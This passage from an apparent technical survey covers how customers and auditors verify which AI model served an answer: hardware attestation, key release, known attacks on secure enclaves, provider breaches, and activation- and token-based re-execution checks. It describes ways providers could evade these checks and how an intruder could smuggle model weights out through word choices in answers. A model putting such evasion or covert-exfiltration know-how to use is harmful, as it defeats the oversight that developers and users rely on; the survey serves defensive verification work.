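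The method does not require a deterministic model, since Sokolov notes that a signature of this kind ties an answer to the machine's state even if the software picked its tokens at random. But an outsider can't confirm the answer by running the model again unless the record also specifies the sampling settings, the random-number generator's state and the exact numerical software.

The evidence also needs to cover preprocessing of the model's input. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed record for a public agency that uses a language model to score grant applications. Software first strips hidden text and metadata, which could contain instructions aimed at the model. The record therefore includes separate hashes of the submitted file and the cleaned text, along with the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time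 and the output. If a rejected applicant suspects that the software removed part of the proposal, an auditor can compare the hashes with the documents. Bicakci says explicitly that the record is not evidence that the score was fair.

### Releasing keys only after a good report

The check described so far happens only if the client remembers to do it. *Key release* makes the check a condition for getting any data. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the key on a separate key server, which gives it only to machines with an acceptable report. A server with the wrong software cannot run the model, even if it has a full copy of the encrypted weights.

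Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange for weights:

1. The program in the TEE copies in the encrypted weights and opens an encrypted connection to the key server.
2. It creates a temporary key pair and sends a signed report that contains the public key.
3. The key server checks the report against its list of approved programs.
4. It encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program that holds the private half can open it.
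5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads the model.

The hospital can do the key server's job itself when it sends a prompt. It checks the report, takes the public key from it and encrypts the patient summary so that only the TEE can read it. It can also encrypt the summary under a key held on a key server and set a rule that only the approved program may have that key. Neither method helps if the encrypted connection ends at the provider's front server, which would decrypt the text and pass it on. In Anthropic's design, a request is readable in two places, the API server, which turns text into tokens, and the loader, so both need protection.

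Where the key server runs determines who could get round the rules. A cloud company's own key service is the easiest to set up, but the company could bypass the policy, and anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit it and decrypt the weights. A key server on the owner's premises avoids both problems, but the owner then has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly, which is hard. A third option is to run the key server inside a TEE as well, so that the key never exists outside one. RAND, a research organisation, defines five security levels for protecting weights, and the top two effectively require this option.

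Owners need to remove old versions with known flaws from the list of approved programs. Otherwise, an attacker can start one of those versions on genuine hardware, pass attestation, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. An owner can also use the list to refuse keys to a withdrawn model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise owners to log every request for a key and, for especially risky models, to keep the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

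### Who offers private inference in late 2026

Providers call the combined product private or confidential inference. The largest companies are at different stages, and what outsiders can check varies more than the marketing suggests.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The customer's device does the checking, encrypting a request only for servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log. Google introduced Private AI Compute in 2025. *OpenPcc* classes Google's system as a TEE-based design but finds its security and privacy assurances hard to verify.

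OpenAI is testing private inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted except inside attested hardware that OpenAI says it can't look into. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company presented the feature at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 and opened it to a small group of business customers on 25 November. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) that the product is at the alpha stage and has no published price. A companion feature runs automated safety reviews without showing the content to OpenAI's staff.

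When Anthropic described its loader in 2025, it called the work early research and promised no product. In September 2026 it announced a different scheme for businesses. According to 凤凰网, data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, and alerts from automated monitoring go straight to the customer. The scheme gives customers control over stored data but, unlike attestation, provides no evidence of which program or model processes that data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch attested services by mid-2027 at about 70%.

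Smaller companies were the first to do this, mostly with open models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists NEAR AI, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes as having services in production, and Microsoft's Azure as having a preview. Such services still handle little traffic. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala, which serves models only from TEEs, received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through the marketplace OpenRouter until 11 November 2026, when the traffic stopped after a security breach. OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so Phala's share was at most 0.3%.

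A hospital that wants attested answers today can get them most easily by using an open model through a specialist provider. For the leading closed models, it may have to join a test programme or wait.

### What a client must check

Software should run most of these checks automatically before every connection, but someone has to review the code by hand once for each new version.

| Check | What can happen if the client skips it |
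|---|---|
| The signature leads to the chip manufacturer's root certificate | A software imitation of a TEE produces a perfectly formed report |
| The certificates and firmware version are still valid | A chip with a known flaw, or a key that the manufacturer has revoked, passes |
| The nonce is the one just sent | The provider shows last month's report from a machine that has changed since |
| Debug mode is off | The operator reads the memory of a genuine TEE running the approved program |
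| The measurement matches code that an independent party has reviewed and rebuilt | A genuine chip faithfully attests a program that leaks prompts or swaps models |
| The connection's key is in the report | An ordinary server forwards a real report and reads everything |
| The GPU has its own valid report, tied to the CPU's session | The prompt and weights go to an unprotected GPU |
| The hash of the weights matches the tested model | The approved software runs a cheaper model |
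| The signature on each answer covers model, system prompt, input and output | Someone edits the answer, or another server writes it |
| The answer is encrypted to a key that only the client holds | A reseller in the middle substitutes its own key and reads the reply |
| The program's version is still on the approved list | An attacker runs an old version with a known flaw |

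## What hardware attestation leaves unproved

Even if the hospital runs every check on that list and all of them pass, the result depends on five assumptions: the chip's key is still secret, nobody with physical access has attacked the chip, the manufacturer is honest, the measured software has no exploitable flaw, and the expected values are correct. Since autumn 2025, every assumption except the manufacturer's honesty has failed in a laboratory, an audit or a working service.

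### Faults in the hardware

Anyone who extracts a chip's attestation key can forge its reports. A forged report can contain the approved measurement, the hospital's nonce and the public key of an ordinary server. The hospital then sends its patient summary to that server, which may be running any model.

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs. According to Intel (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap apply to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extends WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6, which use DDR5. TEE.fail also works against AMD's SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the stolen attestation keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status". NVIDIA's GPUs are exposed indirectly, because software in the CPU's TEE checks the GPU, and a client that receives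 a forged CPU report has no evidence that this check took place. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with the stolen keys can run AI workloads without TEE protection.

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks take less than an hour and require physical access to the server and about $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, according to a press report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A provider that owns its servers has both physical access and control of the operating system.

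A verifier can't tell a forged report from a real one. TEE.fail demonstrated this with a forged TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A client that compared the measurement with its expected value would have rejected that report, but a forger can copy the expected value.

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to resist physical attacks of this kind, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. Firmware updates can't remove the weakness, so affected machines will have it for as long as they are in use. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to counter. His criticism is fair where the customer fears the provider itself, but it matters less to a customer who mainly fears remote intruders, or administrators who can't enter the machine room.

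### The manufacturer and the law

The manufacturer's key is the root of trust, so every client would accept a fake chip certified by a dishonest manufacturer. Legal compulsion is a more plausible danger than fraud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they ship, though it calls this speculative. With a national security letter, the US government can demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. On this argument, one letter to the chip's manufacturer and another to the cloud company could obtain both the keys and the encrypted data, though neither letter would be enough alone. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, sees its purpose more modestly, as making compelled disclosure too expensive, and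 thinks it is a mistake to try to eliminate the need to trust the host.

The hospital would not notice, but the risk is mainly to its patients' privacy, since a government that wants records has little reason to swap in a cheaper model. When rival states check each other's compliance with a treaty, the manufacturer's honesty is a central problem, so some designs avoid a shared trusted chip.

### Faults in the attested software

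A genuine chip can attest a flawed program. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs models on the company's servers. On 8 November 2026, the intruder could read requests on one server while the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. NEAR AI states that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

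Attestation would not have revealed the intrusion. The server had started with the approved program, and code that an intruder injects later doesn't change a start-up measurement. Miller traces the flaw to a weight-update function that NEAR AI's configuration had left without a password. NEAR AI reported that data had been exposed but did not report any substituted models. However, if software in the TEE holds the key that signs answers, an intruder who can run code there might also be able to sign another model's answers together with the approved model's hash.

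The measurement can also leave out something that affects the program. The security company Trail of Bits audited a system that Meta built to summarise encrypted messages inside TEEs, and found 28 issues before launch, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded configuration settings after the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load code that logged every message. In another, the measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware to the virtual machine, so a malicious host could have used false tables to reach protected memory. The attestation report would have stayed valid in both cases.

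Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four before launch, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation gaps rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other deployments to repeat them.

### Wrong expected values

A client can do every comparison correctly and still accept compromised firmware if it reads a value from the wrong source. WhatsApp's client checked that AMD's firmware was recent enough, but it read the version from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could have reported a false version. Meta changed the client to read the version from AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware can't forge.

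Sometimes nobody outside the cloud company can tell what code an expected value represents. Google signs the start-up firmware of its confidential machines and publishes the binary, but it had not published the source code when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. A client could confirm that the machine was running the firmware Google intended, but had no practical way to learn what that firmware did. On Microsoft's Azure, the TDX launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system. Microsoft has published the source code of that layer, but outsiders can't rebuild it and match the result to a running machine.

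If the expected value is wrong, the client sees a match and has no reason to look further. Somebody has to examine the software behind the value to find the error.

### Faults outside the TEE and the November 2026 canary study

A TEE also depends on ordinary systems around it. Phala serves models and rents out confidential virtual machines. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the interface that controls those machines. An attacker altered some customers' machines and may have read secrets after start-up. Phala later wrote that the attack lasted about a day and that a customer noticed it before the company's own monitoring did.

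*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) provides much broader evidence about providers. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, and his team used canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Between July and November 2026, they sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web link and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

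At least three providers had intruders, one of them since mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, described in The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the researchers sent one provider a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request, and the attacker copied every one. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, so the theft probably happened where requests first arrive, before any TEE further inside could protect them.

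Other leaks happened without a break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered very low prices and logged what customers sent. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so even customers who got the right model did not get the configuration they had tested. A Chinese AI lab, which the researchers did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention, a setting under which the provider is not supposed to store prompts.

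OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers, notified potentially affected customers and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the canary method for continuous use, checking whether providers forward requests to third parties, and requiring validation before it restores an endpoint's status. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

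Miller writes that the TEE provider Phala was apparently among them. One provider is too few to estimate a failure rate, though its presence looks bad for the technology because TEE providers together handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. In Miller's account, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. The case is therefore poor evidence that the hardware fails, but it does show why customers should check an attestation report rather than accept a provider's statement that it uses TEEs.

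The study cannot show that the other providers stole nothing. A canary reveals a thief only if the thief uses the secret, so someone who quietly collects patient records would go undetected. The study also did not test which model had answered.

### What the remedies can reach

Installing firmware updates promptly closes flaws that an attacker can exploit through software, as long as clients reject machines without the updates. It doesn't help against the physical attacks of 2025.

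*Open source code and reproducible builds* let an outsider connect a measurement to readable code, but someone still has to find the flaws in that code. NEAR AI's code and configuration were public, and teemoon, which makes a client app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image since July. In August it warned that SGLang's control functions required no password, but it missed the two further weaknesses that the intruder combined. Miller describes a similar failure at Venice, a reseller whose server could replace the key used to encrypt answers. Four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed this. He knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice rely on, and of no bug bounty that covers any private inference provider. Trail of Bits found flaws in a system built by a company as large as Meta, so more paid audits would probably find more flaws.

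*Public logs of measurements*, like the logs of signed models, help uncover misuse only after it has happened. If clients refuse measurements missing from the log, a provider can't give one customer a special version without leaving a public record. The logs don't record inputs that the measurement leaves out.

Independent verifiers relieve customers of some of this work. The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* re-checks the attestation evidence of several providers every day and scores them in eight areas. A hospital without specialists could use such a service to learn that a provider's software has changed. But the registry checks the same kind of report that the hospital would receive, so a good forgery would deceive both.

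*Guarded premises* are the main defence against physical attacks. Large cloud companies have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and an attacker would need an accomplice inside. Meta limits which processors its system accepts, partly for this reason. But the customer also needs evidence that the machine is in the guarded building, and an ordinary TDX report doesn't contain any. The Ritual employee points out that he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get a report that looks like one from Google's data centre. Azure adds a signature showing that the machine belongs to Microsoft's cloud.

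Intel has specified a similar signature, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would let any operator vouch for a particular processor, but the software for it was not yet available when he wrote. A group of TEE companies is building an alternative, Proof of Cloud. After TEE.fail, Phala told customers that their workloads were "secure and continuously verified" and presented Proof of Cloud as the answer. According to the Ritual employee, only the most basic level of Proof of Cloud was operating, in which people confirm that a provider controls a given machine, and the planned public register could not yet be searched.

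The hospital can also plant its own canaries, such as a fake login in an invented patient summary. This takes little effort and needs no cooperation from the provider, but it tests only whether someone reads and uses the data.

### Who controls the building

A provider that keeps its own servers in its own building can take its time attacking them. A valid report from such a provider gives good assurance against careless configuration, staff who can log in to the host but not touch the machine, and many remote intruders. It gives little assurance against the owner, who could spend about $1,000 once on an attack and then save money on every answer by running a cheaper model. The owner would still risk a whistleblower and a ruined reputation, but a customer might trust a provider without attestation for the same reasons. If the hospital seriously suspects the owner, it needs evidence that doesn't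 depend on the chip's key.

A state that runs the model itself is even harder to check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting deployed models and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model.

The hospital has more reason to trust the provider's reports if the provider rents its machines in a large cloud company's data centre. To forge a report from one of those machines, the provider would need help from someone inside the data centre. If the cloud company signs a statement that the processor is on its premises, the hospital can reasonably conclude that the approved software started there and that the provider did not physically tamper with the machine. This conclusion depends on trusting the cloud company, the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the software. Without the signed statement, the reports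 may come from a machine on the provider's own premises, and the hospital should treat the provider as one that controls the building.

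## Model-internal attestation: checking an answer against the model's activations

Even if a provider can forge hardware reports, its answers still depend on the internal values of the model that produces them. A verifier with a copy of the advertised model can run the same prompt and compare the results. This check is called re-execution, and it does not rely on any key in the provider's chips. For a closed model, though, only the developer or someone given the weights can do it. Whoever reruns a prompt also sees its contents, so the hospital may prefer to test with prompts about invented patients, as long as the provider can't tell them from real ones.

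### Why honest runs differ

The same weights, prompt and random numbers often give different answers, because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

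Each activation in a language model is a sum of thousands of products. The order in which a GPU adds them depends on the type of GPU, its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic), how many GPUs share the work, and the batch (the group of requests the server processes together). The hospital's prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations when the server is busy than when it is quiet, even if nobody is cheating.

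The differences are usually tiny, but they can decide which token wins if two have almost equal scores. From that point the two texts part, since every token depends on the ones before it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different texts. Kernels that always add in the same order would allow an exact comparison, but only between machines with the same hardware and software. In other cases the verifier has to tolerate small differences and decide how large they may be. (Zero-knowledge proofs of inference need no such tolerance, but they cost far more to produce.)

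### Comparing tokens

The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the model in one pass instead of generating its own answer. This gives the model's scores at every position, given the provider's text up to that point, so if an honest provider's result differs from the verifier's at one position, the difference does not affect the comparison at the next. The pass is three to five times as fast as generating the answer, because the GPU can work on all the positions at once.

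Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, also removes most of the randomness. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score:

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. The token with the highest z wins. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number from which software can regenerate the whole sequence, so a verifier with the seed can work out which token the model should have picked. It then calculates

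margin = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

The margin is zero if the provider's token is the same as the verifier's top-scoring token. If the verifier computes a score of 12.41 for "aspirin" and 12.40 for "heparin", and the provider wrote "heparin", the margin is 0.01. Rounding is a plausible explanation for a margin that small, but not for a margin of 5. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

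To set a threshold, the verifier collects answers from configurations it trusts, averages the margins over batches of tokens, and picks a value that very few honest batches exceed. The table shows how well this worked on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models studied. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), restricted to thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The last two columns are for Activation-DiFR, which compares activations instead of tokens.

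| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Activations at 2 tokens | Activations at 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens rounded to 8 bits | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

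A few hundred tokens were nearly enough to detect 4-bit weights, which a provider has a financial reason to use. The token test missed the small temperature change even with 10,000 tokens, because the honest runs came from two types of GPU and differed too much from one another. When the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

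Whoever runs the test also has to decide which differences to accept as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran this model in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, another common serving program, the margins were about as large as those caused by the 8-bit rounding in the table. They left these runs out of the honest group, so a provider that used Hugging Face's software could fail the test even if it served the model honestly.

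The seed prevents an easy form of cheating. Without it, a verifier can measure only how surprising the tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until this average matched the original model's. A test based on that average then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

In a November 2025 test of the method, five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B each received 2,000 prompts, with random sampling switched off so that no seed was needed. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. The test did not show whether the differences came from the weights,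 and a published manifest that covered the template would have answered part of that question.

A dishonest provider could also use the real model only when a customer switches sampling off. The verifier can check ordinary, sampled traffic only if the provider accepts a seed from the customer and discloses how it picks tokens.

### Comparing activations

A cheaper version of a model often picks the same token as the original, so comparing tokens can miss the change. Activations are more sensitive evidence because they differ even when the token is the same, but their size makes them harder to use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer alone produces 8,192 bytes per token.

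*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. At every 32nd token, the provider keeps the 128 largest activations of the last layer, because rounding affects large numbers least. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes less space than a list, and sends the polynomial with the answer. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the results.

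Computers store these numbers in a form like scientific notation, as a power of two and a string of digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 powers of two differ. Where the powers match, the check compares the digits on a scale from 0 to 127, and fails if the mean difference is above 10 or the median difference is above 8.

In tests of TOPLOC, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched powers, even across different GPUs and kernels. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125, so TOPLOC made no errors. Ong and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at the honest runs, which biases the result in TOPLOC's favour, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that a somewhat different threshold would also have made no errors.

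Subtler changes are harder to catch. They found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference and expect minor prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be difficult to detect. A malicious customer might also search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check.

Activation-DiFR compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. This gives a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves the distance between any two lists. For the same accuracy, it needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC.

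The table shows that Activation-DiFR could not detect a wrong seed, which points to the main weakness of activation checks. These checks show that the real model processed the text, but not that the real model generated it. A provider can generate the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the real model once, and send the correct activations. This can save money because processing a finished text costs much less than generating one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that still having to pay for running the real model removes the incentive to cheat, but if the small model costs a tenth as much as the real one and the single pass costs a quarter as much, the provider pays 35% of what it would cost to generate the answer honestly and passes every activation check.

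The token test closes this gap because the real model, using the customer's seed, would rarely pick the same words as the small model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests for applications that need the most confidence.

### How many answers to check

A verifier does not have to rerun every answer. If a fraction f of the answers is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

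1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance of detecting fraud is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This is practically the same whether the provider has written a hundred thousand answers or a hundred million. Rarer fraud requires more checks, about 3,000 for a 95% chance at f = 0.1%. Rival states could use the same calculation under a treaty if they agreed on whose machines would do the rerunning.

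The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false answer. If it recognises only half of them, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching one. False alarms are a bigger problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will raise at least one false alarm in 300 checks about 95% of the time, so the verifier can't tell from a single alarm whether a provider is cheating. It has to compare the number of alarms with the number it would expect from an honest provider, and it needs far more checks to detect a small excess.

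The provider must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how a company trained a language model using computers it did not control. The owners of these computers generated text and sent a TOPLOC commitment with it. The company could check the text up to 100 times as fast as it was generated. It paid the owners for valid batches and penalised them for invalid ones. Random checks can keep the owners honest if the penalty is large enough. If a verifier checks 1% of answers, the penalty must be more than 100 times what the provider saves on one false answer.

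Developers can use re-execution to monitor their own servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights a few bits at a time through the choice of words in ordinary answers. To detect this, a separate gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a random sample. The intruder can send one bit when rounding leaves two acceptable tokens, but can't send anything without risking detection when the seed leaves only one.

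On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the information that an intruder could send unnoticed to less than 0.5%. Stealing a 1 TB model from a server that sends out about that much text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. These figures assume that the log is accurate and that the intruder has no other way to get data out.

About 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible score, which could cause false alarms, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test of how highly the model had ranked the token before noise was added. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in their abstract and as 0.01% in their introduction, a difference that would matter to a security team handling millions of messages. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with tests that a verifier can evaluate at any time, without fixing the number of checks beforehand.

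### Why the commitment must come before the challenge

Random checks help little if the provider can produce the evidence after learning what the verifier will check. The history of SVIP, an early activation check, shows how a provider can exploit this.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let customers check a provider without a copy of the model. The provider compresses the model's activations for the prompt into a vector of about 4 KB and returns it with the answer. A small network then predicts facts about the prompt from the vector, such as which words it contains. A trusted platform has trained this network only on the advertised model's activations, so it should fail on any other model's. In tests on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider in 3.49% of queries on average and accepted a smaller model in under 3%. Each check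 took less than 0.01 seconds.

In the simplest version, a provider could skip the model and calculate a vector that passed the network's check 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore added a secret that the provider is not supposed to know. Ong and colleagues object that a provider could learn it by signing up as a customer.

The secret does not stop a provider that has the real model from substituting another. The vector depends on the prompt, not the answer, so the provider can run the real model on the prompt and use a cheaper one to write the reply. Liu tested a variant in which the verifier requests the vector after the answer is sent, and it failed to detect any of the 11 substitutes he tried.

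Liu proposes that the provider commit to its activations at the moment it answers:

1. The two sides agree on a layer of the model and on a public *sparse autoencoder* for it. This is a network that rewrites the layer's activations as a mixture of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active for any one token. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as a grammatical pattern.
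2. At each position in the text, the provider keeps the 32 most active features and their values.
3. It hashes them together with the model's name, a nonce and the hashes of the prompt and answer. It builds a Merkle tree over all the positions and publishes the root with the answer.
4. The verifier picks positions at random. The provider reveals the features there, and the verifier checks each Merkle path against the root.
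5. The verifier compares the features with reference values and rejects the session if they deviate too much.

The reference values come from 96 short "probe" prompts, which cover skills such as arithmetic and factual recall. For each probe, the verifier calculates

z = the mean of |f − μ| / σ over the probe's 32 features

where f is the value that the provider committed to (zero if the feature is not among its 32), μ is the real model's usual value and σ is the normal variation between honest runs. It averages z over the probes and compares the result with a threshold.

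Liu tested this method on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The method rejected all 17 substitutes in his main test and caught each of the 11 that the SVIP-style check missed. On Qwen3-1.7B, where it rejected scores above 1.509, four ordinary substitutes scored between 52 and 81. The closest attempt, a smaller Qwen model with an adapter trained to imitate the real model's activations, scored 4.19, and the training made it noticeably worse at predicting text. The commitment added at most 2.1% to processing time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handled one at a time.

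### Doubts about the feature traces

Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs on Qwen3-1.7B, so none of those runs could exceed it. He had based an earlier threshold of 1.13 on the first 64 runs, and 24 of the 48 runs he added later exceeded it. He calculates with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 2.64%, but that calculation is valid only for a threshold fixed before the runs.

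A provider can also let a cheap model answer and run the real one only to produce the trace. The Merkle root doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the trace without proving that the trace and the answer came from the same model. Liu measured the cost of this trick at 97% of honest service, so the provider would save only 3%. But he measured it on a single GPU and says the figure ignores parallel hardware and the sharing of intermediate results. A provider that runs the real model in one fast pass over the finished text might spend much less.

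It is also unclear whether the references can score an ordinary session. The references come from the real model's activations on 96 fixed prompts, while the hospital asks about chest pain. Liu reports no scores for ordinary sessions and describes his honest runs as "synthetic".

Liu calculates the lowest score that any set of 32 features could get, to show that nobody can invent a trace without running the real model. The 96 probes involve 1,472 different features, so any 32 leave most of the references unmatched, and the score can't fall below about 37. But an honest provider also commits to only 32 features at each position. Unless the verifier somehow compares each position only with probes that suit it, the same minimum would seem to apply to honest sessions, and the verifier would reject them all. Liu does not address this.

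If the scoring works only on the probe prompts, which are public, a provider can recognise them and use the real model for those alone. A verifier that has the weights could still use the commitment by rerunning the text and comparing the features at the opened positions directly, much as TOPLOC does with the largest activations.

All these results come from one independent researcher and cover models with up to 9 billion parameters. Liu's opening example uses a model with 70 billion parameters, but he writes that nobody had released sparse autoencoders for models of that size, so the method remains untested on them.

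### Signatures in the output and watermarks in the weights

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use a regularity in the output of nearly every current language model that the provider does not have to add. Just before its last step, the model rescales its d activations to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere in d dimensions. The last step multiplies them by a matrix, which stretches and rotates the sphere into a d-dimensional ellipse. The logarithms of the model's token probabilities, its *log-probabilities*, therefore lie on this ellipse, which is different for each model. To check an output, a verifier reverses the last step and checks whether the result has the right length.

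In a test with four open models, the one that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method could also distinguish the finished Olmo 2 model from the version saved just before training ended. A verifier needs the log-probabilities for only one token and doesn't need the prompt or most of the weights.

A forger without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The ellipse has about d²/2 unknown numbers, so the forger needs roughly that many complete sets of log-probabilities, and each set takes many queries because services reveal only a few values at a time. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the number of queries grows as d³ log d and the time to fit the ellipse as d⁶. They recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with d = 64. For a model with d = 4,096, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the fitting would take about 69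 billion times as long.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) cites a faster fitting method whose running time grows roughly as d^4.7, but a forger would still need on the order of d³ queries, or about 69 billion. Nobody has proved that a forger has to find the ellipse first, and the paper treats forging single outputs as an open question.

The ellipse would be of limited use to the hospital. The service has to return log-probabilities, and the signature resists forgery only if the model is closed, since anyone can compute the ellipse of an open model. Anyone who can check the ellipse can also forge the signature, so a developer would share the ellipse with a trusted auditor and not with every customer. The ellipse also depends only on the model's last layers, so a provider could prune or quantise the earlier layers and the output would still lie on the ellipse.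 Log-probabilities saved from somebody else's request would also pass, because the check does not involve the prompt.

*AttestLLM* (2025) deals with models that run on the customer's device. To protect its intellectual property, the device's manufacturer encodes a device-specific watermark in every layer of the model, with changes small enough to preserve the model's quality, and a TEE in the device checks for it. If the hospital bought tablets with a built-in model, the manufacturer could use the watermark to confirm that the authorised model was installed, but the hospital would get no evidence about a particular answer. Anyone who can break the TEE can also defeat the check.

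### Identity without assurance of safety

A match in any of these checks, like a matching hash, identifies the model but is no evidence of its intentions or safety. If the advertised model recommends the wrong dose, the verifier's copy does too, and the check passes.

Some sparse-autoencoder features have a recognisable meaning. Liu switched off the features linked to four kinds of skill to see whether each change mainly affected the matching skill. It did for three of them, including factual recall, but not for the ability to continue a repeated pattern. He claims only a partial view of how the model works, and the hospital still has to test whether the model gives safe advice about chest pain.

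## Proving the computation with zero-knowledge proofs

Only the developer of a closed model, and the few people it gives the weights to, can rerun a prompt to check an answer. A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets everyone else check the answer on an ordinary computer, without trusting any chip. Generating the proof takes the provider extra computing time, and until recently it took too much to be practical for large models.

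The provider proves a statement of this form:

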